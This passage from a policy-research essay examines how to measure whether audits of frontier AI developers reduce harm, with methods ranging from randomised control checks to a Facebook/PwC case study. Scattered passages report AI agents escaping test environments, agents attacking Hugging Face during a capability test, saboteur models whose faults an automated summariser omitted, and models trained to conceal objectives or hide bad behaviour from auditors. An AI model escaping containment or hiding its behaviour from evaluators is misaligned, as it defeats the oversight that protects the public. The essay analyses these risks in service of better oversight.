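#### Synthetic controls

When no single company makes a fair comparison, researchers can build one from a weighted mix of several. They choose the weights so that the mix matches the audited company's record before the audits began, and then estimate

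effect in year *t* = *Y*ₜ − (*w*₁*Y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*Y*₂ₜ + …)

where *Y* is the harm at the audited company, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the harm at unaudited ones, and the weights *w* add up to one. Economists have used this method to study a tobacco control programme in California, with a mix of other states standing in for California without the programme.

Researchers can get a useful figure for cigarette sales every year, but their counts of serious AI incidents are mostly zero. Almost any weighted mix of other developers would therefore match the audited company's past record, so the choice of weights would be arbitrary.

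There would also be too few companies to rule out chance. The usual check is to repeat the calculation for each unaudited company, as if it had been the audited one, and see whether the audited company still has the largest gap. With four unaudited companies, it would have the largest gap 20% of the time by chance. The method needs at least 19 unaudited companies to reach the conventional 5% standard.

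#### Who counts as unaudited?

All these designs work only if some developers have no auditor, and such developers are becoming scarce. The White House accord commits six companies to an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method. One company might therefore invite a thorough investigation and another a brief review, and a researcher who recorded both as audited would be grouping very different things together.

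Brundage and colleagues hope that lessons from audits will spread between companies. That would improve safety, but it would also make the effect of audits harder to detect, because the comparison group would improve too. Suppose the comparison group in the invented case gets half the benefit through voluntary audits and borrowed lessons. Its yearly risk would be 9.3% instead of 10%, and the study would need about 28,000 developer-years in each group instead of 7,300.

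Voluntary audits add another source of error, because careful companies will probably volunteer first. If two of the five invented developers are careful and each have a yearly risk of 5%, while the other three each have a risk of 13.3%, the average is still 10%. If only the two careful developers hire auditors, their risk will be 62% lower than that of the others even if the auditors achieve nothing. California's system of designated verification organisations relies on volunteers, so any comparison of its participants with other companies will have this problem.

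The bias can also run the other way. A developer may invite outsiders in after a disaster, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and audits would then appear linked to danger. Such a company's record will probably improve afterwards whatever the auditors do, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

### What can be assigned by lot

Randomisation solves the problem of volunteers, because selection by lottery doesn't depend on how careful a company is. Regulators in other fields already use it. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large trial of a federal programme aimed at workplaces whose injury rates were two to four times the national average. A legislature is unlikely to leave some frontier developers unaudited for the sake of an experiment, and with five developers it would learn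 little if it did. But it could require audits of them all and randomise some of the details.

The auditor is one of these details. If a lottery matched developers with qualified audit firms each year, differences between firms' results couldn't come from careful developers choosing particular firms. Researchers could learn which firms report more faults, and whether developers assigned to strict firms repair more of them. Auditing the five developers every year for four years would yield 20 audits. If strict firms did half of these and lenient firms did the other half, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.25 standard deviations. Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, so they would have to agree to the lottery. A lottery would be easier to introduce if the state assigned auditors to developers, an option that Governor Newsom's recommendations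 raise for California.

The date of the audit is easier to randomise. The Joint Commission's unannounced hospital visits allowed researchers to compare each hospital during a visit with the same hospital at other times, and AI companies keep much more detailed records than hospitals do. Suppose the week of each audit were drawn by lot from the whole year. A researcher could count the overdue security repairs at every developer each week, then check whether the number falls when the auditor arrives and rises again after the auditor leaves. This would show whether audits change behaviour, and for how long. It couldn't measure the effect of knowing that an auditor might come at any time, because that effect would be present in every week.

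The most promising lottery selects which internal controls the auditor examines closely. An internal control is a check or procedure, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model, or an alarm that sounds when an AI agent contacts an outside website. A large developer presumably has many of these, so researchers can compare hundreds of controls even if they study only five companies.

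### An experiment on 240 controls

Here is how such an experiment might work, with invented figures:

1. An independent organiser lists 48 controls at each of five developers, 240 in all, and writes a test for each one.
2. A lottery selects half of each developer's controls. The auditor examines these in depth and gives the rest only the ordinary check that the law requires.
3. The auditor reports the faults to the developer, which repairs what it chooses to.
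4. Six months later a second team tests all 240 controls, without knowing which ones the auditor examined in depth.

Suppose that 30% of the controls in the ordinary group fail the later test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% in the other group, the organiser needs

*n* = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 118

controls in each group. So 120 are enough, and the whole experiment could fit into a year.

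The calculation assumes that controls don't affect one another, which is doubtful. Engineers who repair one alarm may notice the same mistake in the next one and fix it too. The ordinary group would then improve as well, and the study would underestimate the benefit. More worryingly, engineers may neglect the other controls while they work on the ones in the auditor's report. If the failure rate fell from 30% to 15% among the reported controls but rose from 30% to 45% among the others, the comparison would suggest a large benefit although the company as a whole was no safer. The organiser can detect this by testing all the controls before and after the audit. Anyone who finds a dangerous fault in the ordinary group must report it at once, even if this spoils part of the comparison.

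#### How clustering changes the number

Controls at one company are likely to succeed or fail together, because the same managers and engineers look after them. Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if controls at the same company are no more alike than controls at different ones, and 1 if they always give the same result. If a lottery assigns whole groups of *m* controls together, the required number rises by the design effect:

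*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

A trial in day care centres shows how much this can increase the required sample size. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* reports that the trial would have needed 31 children if each child could be assigned separately. The researchers had to assign whole centres, with about 30 children each and an estimated ρ of 0.102. The design effect was 1 + 29 × 0.102 = 3.958, so they needed 123 children.

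In the AI experiment, if the lottery assigned whole companies and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 47 × 0.1 = 5.7, and each group would need about 680 controls. At 48 controls per company, that means 15 companies per group, or 30 in total, and there are fewer than 30 frontier developers.

This is why the lottery should take place inside each company. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, found that the design effect depends on both ρ and how unevenly the two groups are spread across the centres. If half of each company's controls are in each group, a badly run company lowers the results of both groups, so the differences between companies largely cancel out. The required sample size may even fall a little. *Effect and feasibility of non-linear periodized resistance training in people with COPD*, the plan for an exercise trial, predicts a design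 effect below 1 for this reason but uses 1 in its calculation as a precaution. Organisers of audit experiments should probably also use 1.

When controls affect one another, an intermediate option is for the lottery to assign all of an engineering team's controls together, so that most of the spillover stays within a group. With six controls per team and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so each group needs 300 controls. Across both groups, each of the five developers would have to test 120 controls, which is a lot but could be managed.

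More controls can't make up for having only five companies, though. If examination works at three and fails at two, a fairly precise estimate of the average effect at those five can still be a poor guide to the effect at a sixth.

### Measures that stand in for harm

An experiment on controls would support the claim that developers act on audits and that their repairs last, but the number of failed controls is still a surrogate for harm. Researchers use surrogates because they are much easier to count. Suppose each developer in the invented case has 50 near misses a year, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment without doing damage. If audits reduced near misses by the same 13.4% as serious incidents, and the counts varied only by chance, a study would need about 16 developer-years in each group, instead of the 7,300 needed to study serious incidents.

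The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate must predict the true outcome, and it must also capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. In symbols,

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

where *T* is the true outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* records who received the treatment. Once researchers know the surrogate, learning who received the treatment should tell them nothing more about the outcome.

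In the CAST trial, suppression of extra heartbeats fell far short of this criterion, because treated patients with a steady heartbeat were in more danger than untreated patients with an equally steady one.

For audits, Prentice's criterion would require that audited and unaudited developers who repair faults equally fast have the same risk of a serious incident. Their risks might differ if the audited developer hurries through the auditor's list and neglects faults that are more dangerous. Researchers can't test this without a large number of serious incidents, which they don't have. So nobody can currently validate a surrogate for frontier AI by this criterion, and researchers have to argue for one from the mechanism, despite the weaknesses of such arguments.

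#### How a target corrupts a measure

A surrogate measure may become inaccurate once somebody uses it to reward or punish a company, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose a developer repairs eight easy faults in 5 days each and two hard, dangerous ones in 90 days each, an average of 22 days. If a regulator then sets a target of 10 days, managers can mark the two hard faults as "accepted risks" and leave them out of the average. The average falls to 5 days, but those two faults now stay open indefinitely.

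| Surrogate | How it could improve without any gain in safety | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Staff stop reporting them | An outside team searches a random sample of the logs |
| Time to fix | Managers reclassify hard faults or start the clock late | The auditor records the date and tracks every fault until a retest |
| Repeat faults | Engineers block the auditor's exact test and leave the weakness | The next auditor tests the same weakness in a new way |
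| Releases delayed | Managers announce an early date that they never meant to keep | The auditor obtains the internal schedule before starting work |

Repeat faults are probably the best of the four measures, because a fault that returns is direct evidence that the repair failed. Delayed releases are the hardest to interpret. A company that expects a strict audit might finish its safety work early and never need a delay, and a disorganised company might delay every release for reasons unrelated to the auditor.

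#### Why better reporting can look like more danger

Researchers see only the near misses that employees report, and an audit can change both how many happen and what share employees report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 20 near misses a year and its staff report a quarter of them, so the records show 5. An auditor then persuades the company to set up a proper reporting system. The next year, near misses fall by 20% to 16, but staff report three quarters of them, so the recorded number rises to 12.

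Something like this could well happen in Illinois. Developers there must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the engrossed text also lets members of the public file reports. If whistleblower protections begin on the same day as the audits, employees will also have new reasons to speak up. A rise in incident reports in 2028 might therefore be a sign that the audits were working rather than failing. A fall could mean that the company was safer or that its staff had become less willing to report incidents.

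The best protection is to count something that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An outside team could draw a random sample of AI agents' activity logs from before and after the audit and count the near misses, using the same definition throughout and without knowing which period each log came from. The developer would have to keep the earlier logs. Ziosi and co-authors describe California's 2025 law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. For studies of audits, these logs would be more valuable than more voluntary reports.

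### Tracing one release decision

Statistical methods need many cases, but investigators can learn something from a single case through process tracing. Historians and political scientists use this method to reconstruct how a decision came about, looking for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under its rivals. It suits frontier AI, where decisions are few and leave long written records.

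Take an invented case. A developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 20 February an auditor reports that the monitoring software misses one class of AI agents, and the release takes place on 10 April. The company says that it delayed the model because of the audit. This may be true, but the company might also have been short of computing power, or its own engineers might already have asked for more time. An investigator would want to see:

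- the release schedule from before the audit, with any conditions for going ahead
- a record of when the auditor delivered the finding, and to whom
- the entry in the company's fault-tracking system, which would reveal whether engineers already knew about the gap and when they planned to close it
- the minutes of the meeting that changed the date, and the messages leading up to it
- the changes that engineers made to the software between 1 March and 10 April, and the results of any retest
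- records bearing on other explanations, such as computing shortages, marketing plans or a request from the government

Some of these could refute the company's account. If the managers chose 10 April before the auditor delivered the finding, the finding didn't cause the delay. A later decision would be only weak evidence for the company's account, because many things happen after an audit without being caused by it.

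Other documents could strongly support the claim that an audit changed a decision. Suppose the minutes record that managers were ready to release the model on 1 March, read the auditor's finding and postponed the release until engineers had closed the gap. An investigator might judge such minutes 50% likely if the audit changed the decision and 5% likely if it didn't. The investigator would then multiply the odds that it did by ten, which would raise a starting estimate of 30% to about 81%. A press release thanking the auditor would barely change the estimate, because a company might publish one whether or not the audit changed the decision.

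The fault-tracking entry is the most important evidence of what the company would have done without the audit. If engineers had found the gap in January and scheduled the repair for February, the audit may have contributed nothing. If they had found it but given it a low priority, the auditor deserves credit for getting the company to act, but not for finding the gap. Investigators should also interview the people at the meeting, separately and soon afterwards, because minutes can leave out the real reason for a decision.

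The Illinois law will require developers to keep only part of this file. They must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, and under the engrossed text the report must describe the auditor's methods and explain any material deviation from the Act. The published copy may contain redactions, but the developer must describe their character and justify them. The text does not specifically require developers to keep their release schedules or the minutes of their release meetings. The audit is yearly and concerns compliance with the Act, so it may not coincide with any release. An investigator would therefore need the developer's cooperation to get most of the important documents.

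The choice of which decisions to trace can also bias a study, because companies will gladly open their files on a release they delayed for safety. A fair study would cover every release in a given year, or a random sample of them, including those that went ahead despite the auditor's objections. If auditors raised serious objections to eight releases and developers postponed only one, a detailed history of that one would make the audits look far more influential than they were.

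## Could an intermediary leave people less safe?

An audit system can do more harm than good even if an auditor once delayed a dangerous release. A hospital might have trusted a bad model because it passed an audit, or a legislature might have dropped a stricter law because audits were already in place. Audit reports don't record such harms, and hardly anyone has measured them.

### False assurance: the Facebook assessments

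In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which reported in 2013, 2015 and 2017. According to EPIC, a privacy group whose complaints helped bring about the order, PwC concluded each time that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

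During the second assessment period, a Cambridge University researcher collected data through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people took his survey, supposedly for academic purposes, but the app also gathered data about their friends. Data on up to 87 million people went to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook found out in late 2015, during the third assessment period, and publicly admitted the transfer in March 2018. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* cautions that nobody had established whether Facebook told PwC.

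PwC's task was narrower than what people tend to expect from an "audit". The order called for an "assessment", and IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* explains that in an assessment the company sets the standard. Facebook (2015) described its programme to the FTC as nine assertions about privacy, supported by 61 controls. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017), addressed to Facebook's management, PwC gave an opinion on management's own assertion, using "Company-specific criteria". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

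One control required app developers to agree to Facebook's data policies. The researcher broke Facebook's terms, but a developer who accepts the terms and then breaks them still satisfies this control, so PwC could have tested it carefully and found nothing wrong. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reports that assessors could also accept written policies as evidence. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors checked whether new employees sat through privacy training, but not whether those employees followed the rules afterwards.

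PwC also left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently. The FTC asked about acquisitions in 2015 and again in 2017. PwC addressed its replies to Facebook, which it called its client. According to EPIC, the FTC accepted the answers without further inquiry.

PwC did report one serious weakness. In 2013 it found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how phone makers handled the user data it shared with them. The public learnt of this only in 2018, from a letter Facebook had sent to a senator (Engadget, *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared*, 2018). Facebook had responded to the finding by lowering the standard. Instead of asking device makers to show that they complied, it asked them to agree to its data policy, and PwC listed no exceptions when it tested the new control.

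These reports could have made people less safe only if somebody relied on them. Gray suggests that consumers may share more personal information if they believe the FTC is guarding it. She doesn't measure this effect, and few users can have read the heavily redacted reports. The FTC is more likely to have relied on them. In 2012 it told a human rights group that the assessments would be an effective way to monitor Facebook's compliance, including its dealings with service providers. Facebook later classified the device makers as service providers.

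EPIC argues that proper assessments would have alerted the FTC long before 2018. That is plausible, but it compares PwC's work with a better audit. To show that PwC's reports did harm, one would need evidence that the FTC would have investigated sooner if Facebook had had no assessor, and the FTC might have done nothing. A favourable assessment also did not always protect a company once the agency had other evidence. PwC gave Google a favourable report in 2012, yet the FTC sued Google for breaking its own privacy order after the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's browser.

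Defenders of auditing can point to the FTC's rule changes in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new order. The FTC summarised the order as letting only the agency and a board committee independent of management approve or remove the assessor, who must "look under the hood" instead of relying solely on what managers say. Facebook's privacy programme also had to cover WhatsApp and Instagram. The FTC's chairman wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" insufficiently rigorous assessors by not approving them again, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019).

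The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, said it had not relied on management's assertions. It concluded that Facebook still had substantial work to do, according to *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021). The FTC later cited Protiviti's findings when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order.

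Facebook got three favourable reports under one set of rules and a much more critical one under another. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook had just rebuilt its privacy programme, and a six-month-old programme is bound to have gaps. It also doesn't show that users became safer. But it suggests that false assurance depends a good deal on who writes the standard and who can dismiss the assessor. An AI auditor who checked a developer only against the developer's own safety policy would be in much the same position as PwC.

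False assurance about AI could also do harm by increasing its use. In the invented case of five developers, audits lower each developer's yearly risk of a serious incident from 10% to 8.7%. Suppose hospitals and banks also use the models more because of favourable reports, so that each incident does 20% more damage. Expected damage is then 0.866 × 1.2, or about 1.04 times what it would have been without audits, even though every developer is safer. The extra use might also prevent some harm, for instance if a model replaced a more error-prone procedure, and the calculation would need to include that.

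### Audits in place of other safeguards

An audit can do harm by displacing a better safeguard. A regulator with few staff may leave the monitoring to auditors, or legislators may accept weaker liability in return for an audit requirement. The early draft of California's SB 813 came close to that trade-off, because it presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

The FTC's orders provide some evidence of the first. Gray recalls that people expected the outside assessments to relieve any concern that the agency lacked the resources to monitor Google and Facebook. David Vladeck, then a senior FTC official, promised that the companies would have to rebuild their business with privacy in mind. He later told MLex, referring to the orders, that "we probably would write them differently".

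The FTC had not left all supervision to the assessors, however. Emails that EPIC obtained show an FTC lawyer complaining in September 2013 that Facebook had refused to answer eight specific questions, which had made a phone call "a waste of time". EPIC describes the agency's later letters as timid. Such timidity would be consistent with the theory that the assessments replaced real supervision, but equally consistent with the theory that the agency would have been timid without them.

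Audits can also strengthen other safeguards. The Living Library's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* summarises a report by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, who think audits could let governments and private bodies share the work of regulation but warn that a poor audit may be used to excuse the harms it was meant to reduce. In Illinois, the state's lawyers could use an unfavourable audit as evidence. Gray recommends making clear that obtaining an assessment does not by itself shield a company from enforcement, and AI laws could do the same. If audits replace other safeguards, any loss depends on what legislators would otherwise have passed, which a state can only estimate. Legislators can also give up audits and keep other safeguards, as California's did in 2025 when they dropped compulsory audits but kept the other duties in SB 53.

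### Auditors who depend on the company

Developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as Facebook did. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's hiring law gives auditors an incentive to meet only its minimum rules on independence, whether or not those rules protect the quality of the work. Companies can also use the label "third-party" loosely. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts that pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, marketed a study as a third-party audit even though it had paid for the study and several of its employees had co-written it. Many researchers protested in an open letter.

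By itself, an auditor's lack of independence only makes an audit less useful. An auditor who suppressed every finding would waste the state's money, but would increase risk only if the reports led someone to be less careful or give up another safeguard.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to depend on it socially. Dario Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, told Krywko that such people get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise colleagues who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

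The safeguards Amodei offered would let evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Even without redactions, these safeguards protect only what an evaluator writes down, and a captured evaluator might never write the criticism.

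Edwards and Chiodo describe a mechanism, but Krywko's article cites no measurement of it. Chiodo's experience gives his opinion some weight, but he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators who get to know the staff will probably become friendly with some of them, although the staff may keep their distance after the dismissals at OpenAI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, consider it reasonable to embed evaluators to get this access, provided that the confidentiality agreements are public. A developer could test the objection by rotating its evaluators and checking whether newcomers report problems that their predecessors saw and let pass.

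Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval. Pooled payment, which was part of the Gujarat reform, would end the developer's control over the auditor's fee, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from growing fond of the developer's staff they work beside. An overseer could help by having people who had never worked at the company repeat some of the evaluators' checks.

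### Harm done by testing

Some tests are themselves dangerous. To find out whether an AI model can break into computer networks, a tester has to let it try, and if the barriers around the test fail, the model may attack a real organisation. This happened in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models have caused incidents too.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test of dangerous abilities belonged to OpenAI, which had to account for what they did. Outside investigators arrived only afterwards. The attack shows that such testing can cause harm, but it would count against outside auditing only if an auditor or an audit law had made OpenAI run a test that it would not otherwise have run.

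An outside tester could cause a similar accident. Testers sometimes work with versions of a model that lack some of the usual guardrails, as UK AISI did with OpenAI's models, and such a version could do more damage if it escaped. But a specialist laboratory might build better barriers than a developer rushing to release a product. No published accident rates seem to show which is safer.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when an outsider runs the test. If the developer supplied the model and the tester built the test environment, each could blame the other, and the victim would have trouble finding out whose mistake it was. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability. A contract could settle practical matters beforehand, including who watches the test,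 who can stop it and who must warn the victims.

### Theft and the loss of safety staff

Auditors need access to technology and data that thieves want to steal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that requiring AI companies to open up their technology and datasets can create security and privacy risks. As an invented example, suppose each organisation that holds a copy of a model has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. If a developer gives copies to three auditors, the yearly chance that at least one copy is stolen rises from 1% to almost 4% (1 − 0.99⁴), assuming the thefts are independent.

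The developer can avoid making extra copies by having auditors work on its premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. But a summary can leave out evidence of a fault, as happened when Anthropic's automated auditor summarised the transcripts of two saboteur models.

Qualified people are scarce too. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Many of these experts would presumably have to come from developers' own safety teams. Cooling-off periods would worsen the shortage, because engineers leaving a developer would have to wait before auditing one.

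The safety staff who remain at the developer would have to spend time answering the auditors' questions. Before the first privacy assessments, an FTC official predicted that each might take six months. If a safety team of 20 spent a tenth of its time on an audit, it would lose the work of two people. Whether this makes the public less safe depends on what the team would have done with that time. Answering an auditor can be a good use of it, as when METR's follow-up question led Anthropic to discover a mistake about its own training.

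### Is current auditing "actively harmful"?

Manheim and colleagues go further than most critics, writing that current approaches to auditing AI are insufficient and "can be actively harmful". They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards. Their paper is a review and an argument, with no data analysis, and some parts of the argument are much better supported than others.

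They first complain that inconsistent standards multiply and go out of date quickly, so nobody knows what a proper audit involves. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents on AI audits of whole systems, provides good evidence of this confusion. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. This shows that the field is immature, but it isn't evidence of harm, because an audit that exists only on paper can't have hurt anyone. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. It says that unverifiable claims to have passed an audit may make harm worse, but a survey of auditors' practices can't establish whether they do.

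Manheim and colleagues also argue that audits easily become "safety-washing" when companies control them, and they cite similar failures in mining and chocolate production. The Facebook assessments support this point well, as they show a company choosing the standard, changing it after an unfavourable finding and getting a better result. They are weaker evidence of harm, because nobody knows what the FTC would have done without them.

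A third objection concerns audits of models still under development. Manheim and colleagues say that if an auditor finds a dangerous fault and the company quietly fixes it, the audit has helped the company release the model and has not acted as a check. They want auditors to report such failures even after the repair, as a financial auditor would report a false statement that the client had since corrected. This is sensible because a company that submits one unsafe model may well submit another.

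Whether a quiet repair does harm depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it would have released the model with the fault, the audit made people safer. If it would have cancelled the release, the audit may have made them less safe, because the repaired model could still contain other faults. The public cases do not show which is more common. UK AISI's work with OpenAI is some evidence of benefit, because the safeguards became harder to break.

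The most alarming claim is that a model might learn to hide its bad behaviour if the developer's own team keeps testing it against simple audits and adjusting it until it passes. Manheim and colleagues say that models have already shown deceptive behaviour, but they admit it is unclear how far the dangers they describe will occur. Researchers have deliberately trained models to conceal an objective, which shows that concealment is possible but not that ordinary auditing produces it. The danger also depends on the developer using the audit results in training, so an outside auditor who kept the tests secret could avoid much of it.

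This last mechanism is as untested as the promised benefits of audits and should be held to the same standard of evidence. Nobody has tested whether the proposed remedy, a standards board, would reduce harm from AI either. Manheim and colleagues point to similar bodies in aviation, nuclear power and accounting, but they acknowledge that a board would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the regulators.

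### How to count the harms

A fair evaluation measures an intermediary's harms and benefits over the same period and against the same counterfactual. A critic can easily break this rule by accident, comparing an audit's benefits with having no audit but its failures with a perfect audit. That critic would count PwC's failure to warn the FTC about the Cambridge Analytica transfer as a harm. Compared with having no audit, the failure was a missing benefit, unless somebody would have discovered the transfer sooner without PwC.

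The table applies the rule to the invented case of five developers and a yearly cost of $50 million. The figures it adds are also invented.

| What the state counts | Yearly risk per developer | Cost per incident avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incidents that audits prevent | 8.7% | $744 million |
| Also a 0.5% yearly chance that an outside test causes a serious incident | 9.2% | $1.2 billion |
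| The same, but the outside test replaces one by the developer with a 0.3% chance | 8.9% | $874 million |
| The same as the row above, and favourable reports make developers careless, which raises the risk left after audits by 15% | 10.2% | No incident avoided |

In the third row, only the 0.2 percentage point difference counts against the audit, because the original 10% already includes accidents in the developer's own tests. An accident at an outside organisation counts as much as one at a customer of the developer.

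The period a study covers matters because harms and benefits can arrive at different times. An accident during a test is immediate, whereas false assurance may build up for years before anyone notices. A study of Facebook's assessments that ended in 2017 would have recorded three favourable reports and missed the scandal. Too short a period can also make an audit look more harmful than it is. If a test causes an accident in its first year but leads to repairs that protect people for five years, a study of the first year alone would count all the harm and only a fifth of the protection.

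## How should decision-makers act before the evidence is in?

Officials must make several decisions about AI audits before anyone could finish a good study of those audits. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set up its register of auditors by 1 December. Compulsory audits begin in Illinois a month later. Waiting for evidence is also a decision, because developers will keep releasing models in the meantime.

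### Who has to prove what?

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess the risks of their models, with third-party audits, before releasing them. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later bill. He also objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a risky setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

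Critics have since held Newsom to this standard. The think tank R Street complains in *California's AI contradiction* that an executive order he signed 18 months after the veto lacks the analytical foundation he had asked for. A later order, in September 2026, at least raised the right question by asking officials for advice on the "potential efficacy" of several measures, including verification organisations inside developers' offices. But Newsom gave them two months, which is enough time to consult experts and far too little to try the idea out. He names four outside experts who advised on the resulting recommendations.

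Newsom's veto message was about evidence of danger, meaning what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. The incidents of 2026 provided much of that evidence, but none that audits reduce the danger. People on both sides of the debate tend to confuse the two. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become compulsory eventually, but thought nobody yet knew what would be effective. It wrote that the way to learn was "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing and a power to block releases. He justified this by saying that the risks were now "clearly here", not by citing a prototype that had worked. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis of SB 813 quotes both Anthropic's 2024 statement and Amodei's.

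The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association, put the burden of proof on the supporters of audits. Two weeks before Newsom signed SB 813, it told the bill's author that the framework was premature. California had no general requirement for AI audits, and its legislators had not decided which uses of AI needed outside checks or what an audit should cover. BSA thought legislators should decide whether and where verification is necessary before creating official bodies to carry it out. It also warned that a state designation would lend credibility to auditors who might not deserve it, since the bill did not require them to show that anyone had independently validated their methods.

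That last objection is strong. BSA is less convincing when it argues that companies should instead run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own products. It calls these tools "proven" on the grounds that companies already use them widely in fields like privacy, but wide use doesn't show that they reduce harm, any more than it would for audits. BSA also represents companies that might have to pay for audits, although one of its members, OpenAI, supported both of California's auditing bills.

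Other industry groups told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". This is a fair description but an awkward argument, because few people will train as AI auditors until somebody requires audits. In July 2025 the Assembly committee tried to address this by adding compulsory audits to SB 53 but delaying them until 2030, so that the profession could grow. The delay would have given audit firms time to hire, but it would not have produced evidence on whether audits work.

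*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to demands for proof before regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their products, so if governments refuse to regulate without evidence, companies have a reason not to look for it or share it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. The paper concludes that governments that want evidence-based policy should begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and outside risk assessments.

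The history of research on auditors supports acting before the evidence is in. Gujarat's High Court had required environmental audits for 13 years before economists tested a better kind, and the study of workplace injuries in California used inspections that the state was already carrying out. Neither study could have happened if officials had waited for its results before requiring audits or inspections. But Gujarat's audits also produced years of reports that the regulator did not believe. The argument for acting early therefore justifies only audit requirements that will yield credible information.

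### When would audits pay for themselves?

Officials can get further by asking how much harm an incident would have to do before audits were worth their cost. This break-even figure is

*H* = *C* ÷ (*N* × *r* × *p*)

where *C* is the yearly cost of the audits, *N* is the number of serious incidents a year without them, *r* is the proportion they prevent if they work, and *p* is the chance that they work.

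In the invented case of five developers, *C* is $50 million, *N* is 0.5 and *r* is 13.4%. After reading reports of repaired faults, the official thought there was a 36% chance that audits work. Audits would therefore prevent an expected 0.5 × 0.134 × 0.36, or about 0.024, incidents a year, and they would repay their cost if a serious incident does more than about $2.0 billion of harm. If auditors also passed a test with planted faults, the official's estimate would rise to 67% and the break-even figure would fall to about $1.1 billion.

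These sums are large but not absurd. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If every serious incident did exactly $1 billion of harm, the official would need to be 74% sure that audits work. Because harm includes deaths, the state also has to put a value on lives. At an assumed $13 million per life, $2.0 billion equals about 150 deaths.

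Whether audits are worth their cost depends on the average harm per incident, which can be very different from the typical harm. Suppose that 99 out of 100 serious incidents do $500 million of harm each and the other one does $200 billion. The average is about $2.5 billion, so audits are worth their cost at 36%, although they would lose money on 99 incidents out of 100. Two officials who agree about what auditors do may therefore still disagree about whether audits are worthwhile, because only one of them thinks a $200 billion incident could happen. Audits would also have to be as good at preventing the extreme incident as the ordinary ones. If they prevented only the ordinary ones, they would not repay their cost even if they were certain to work.

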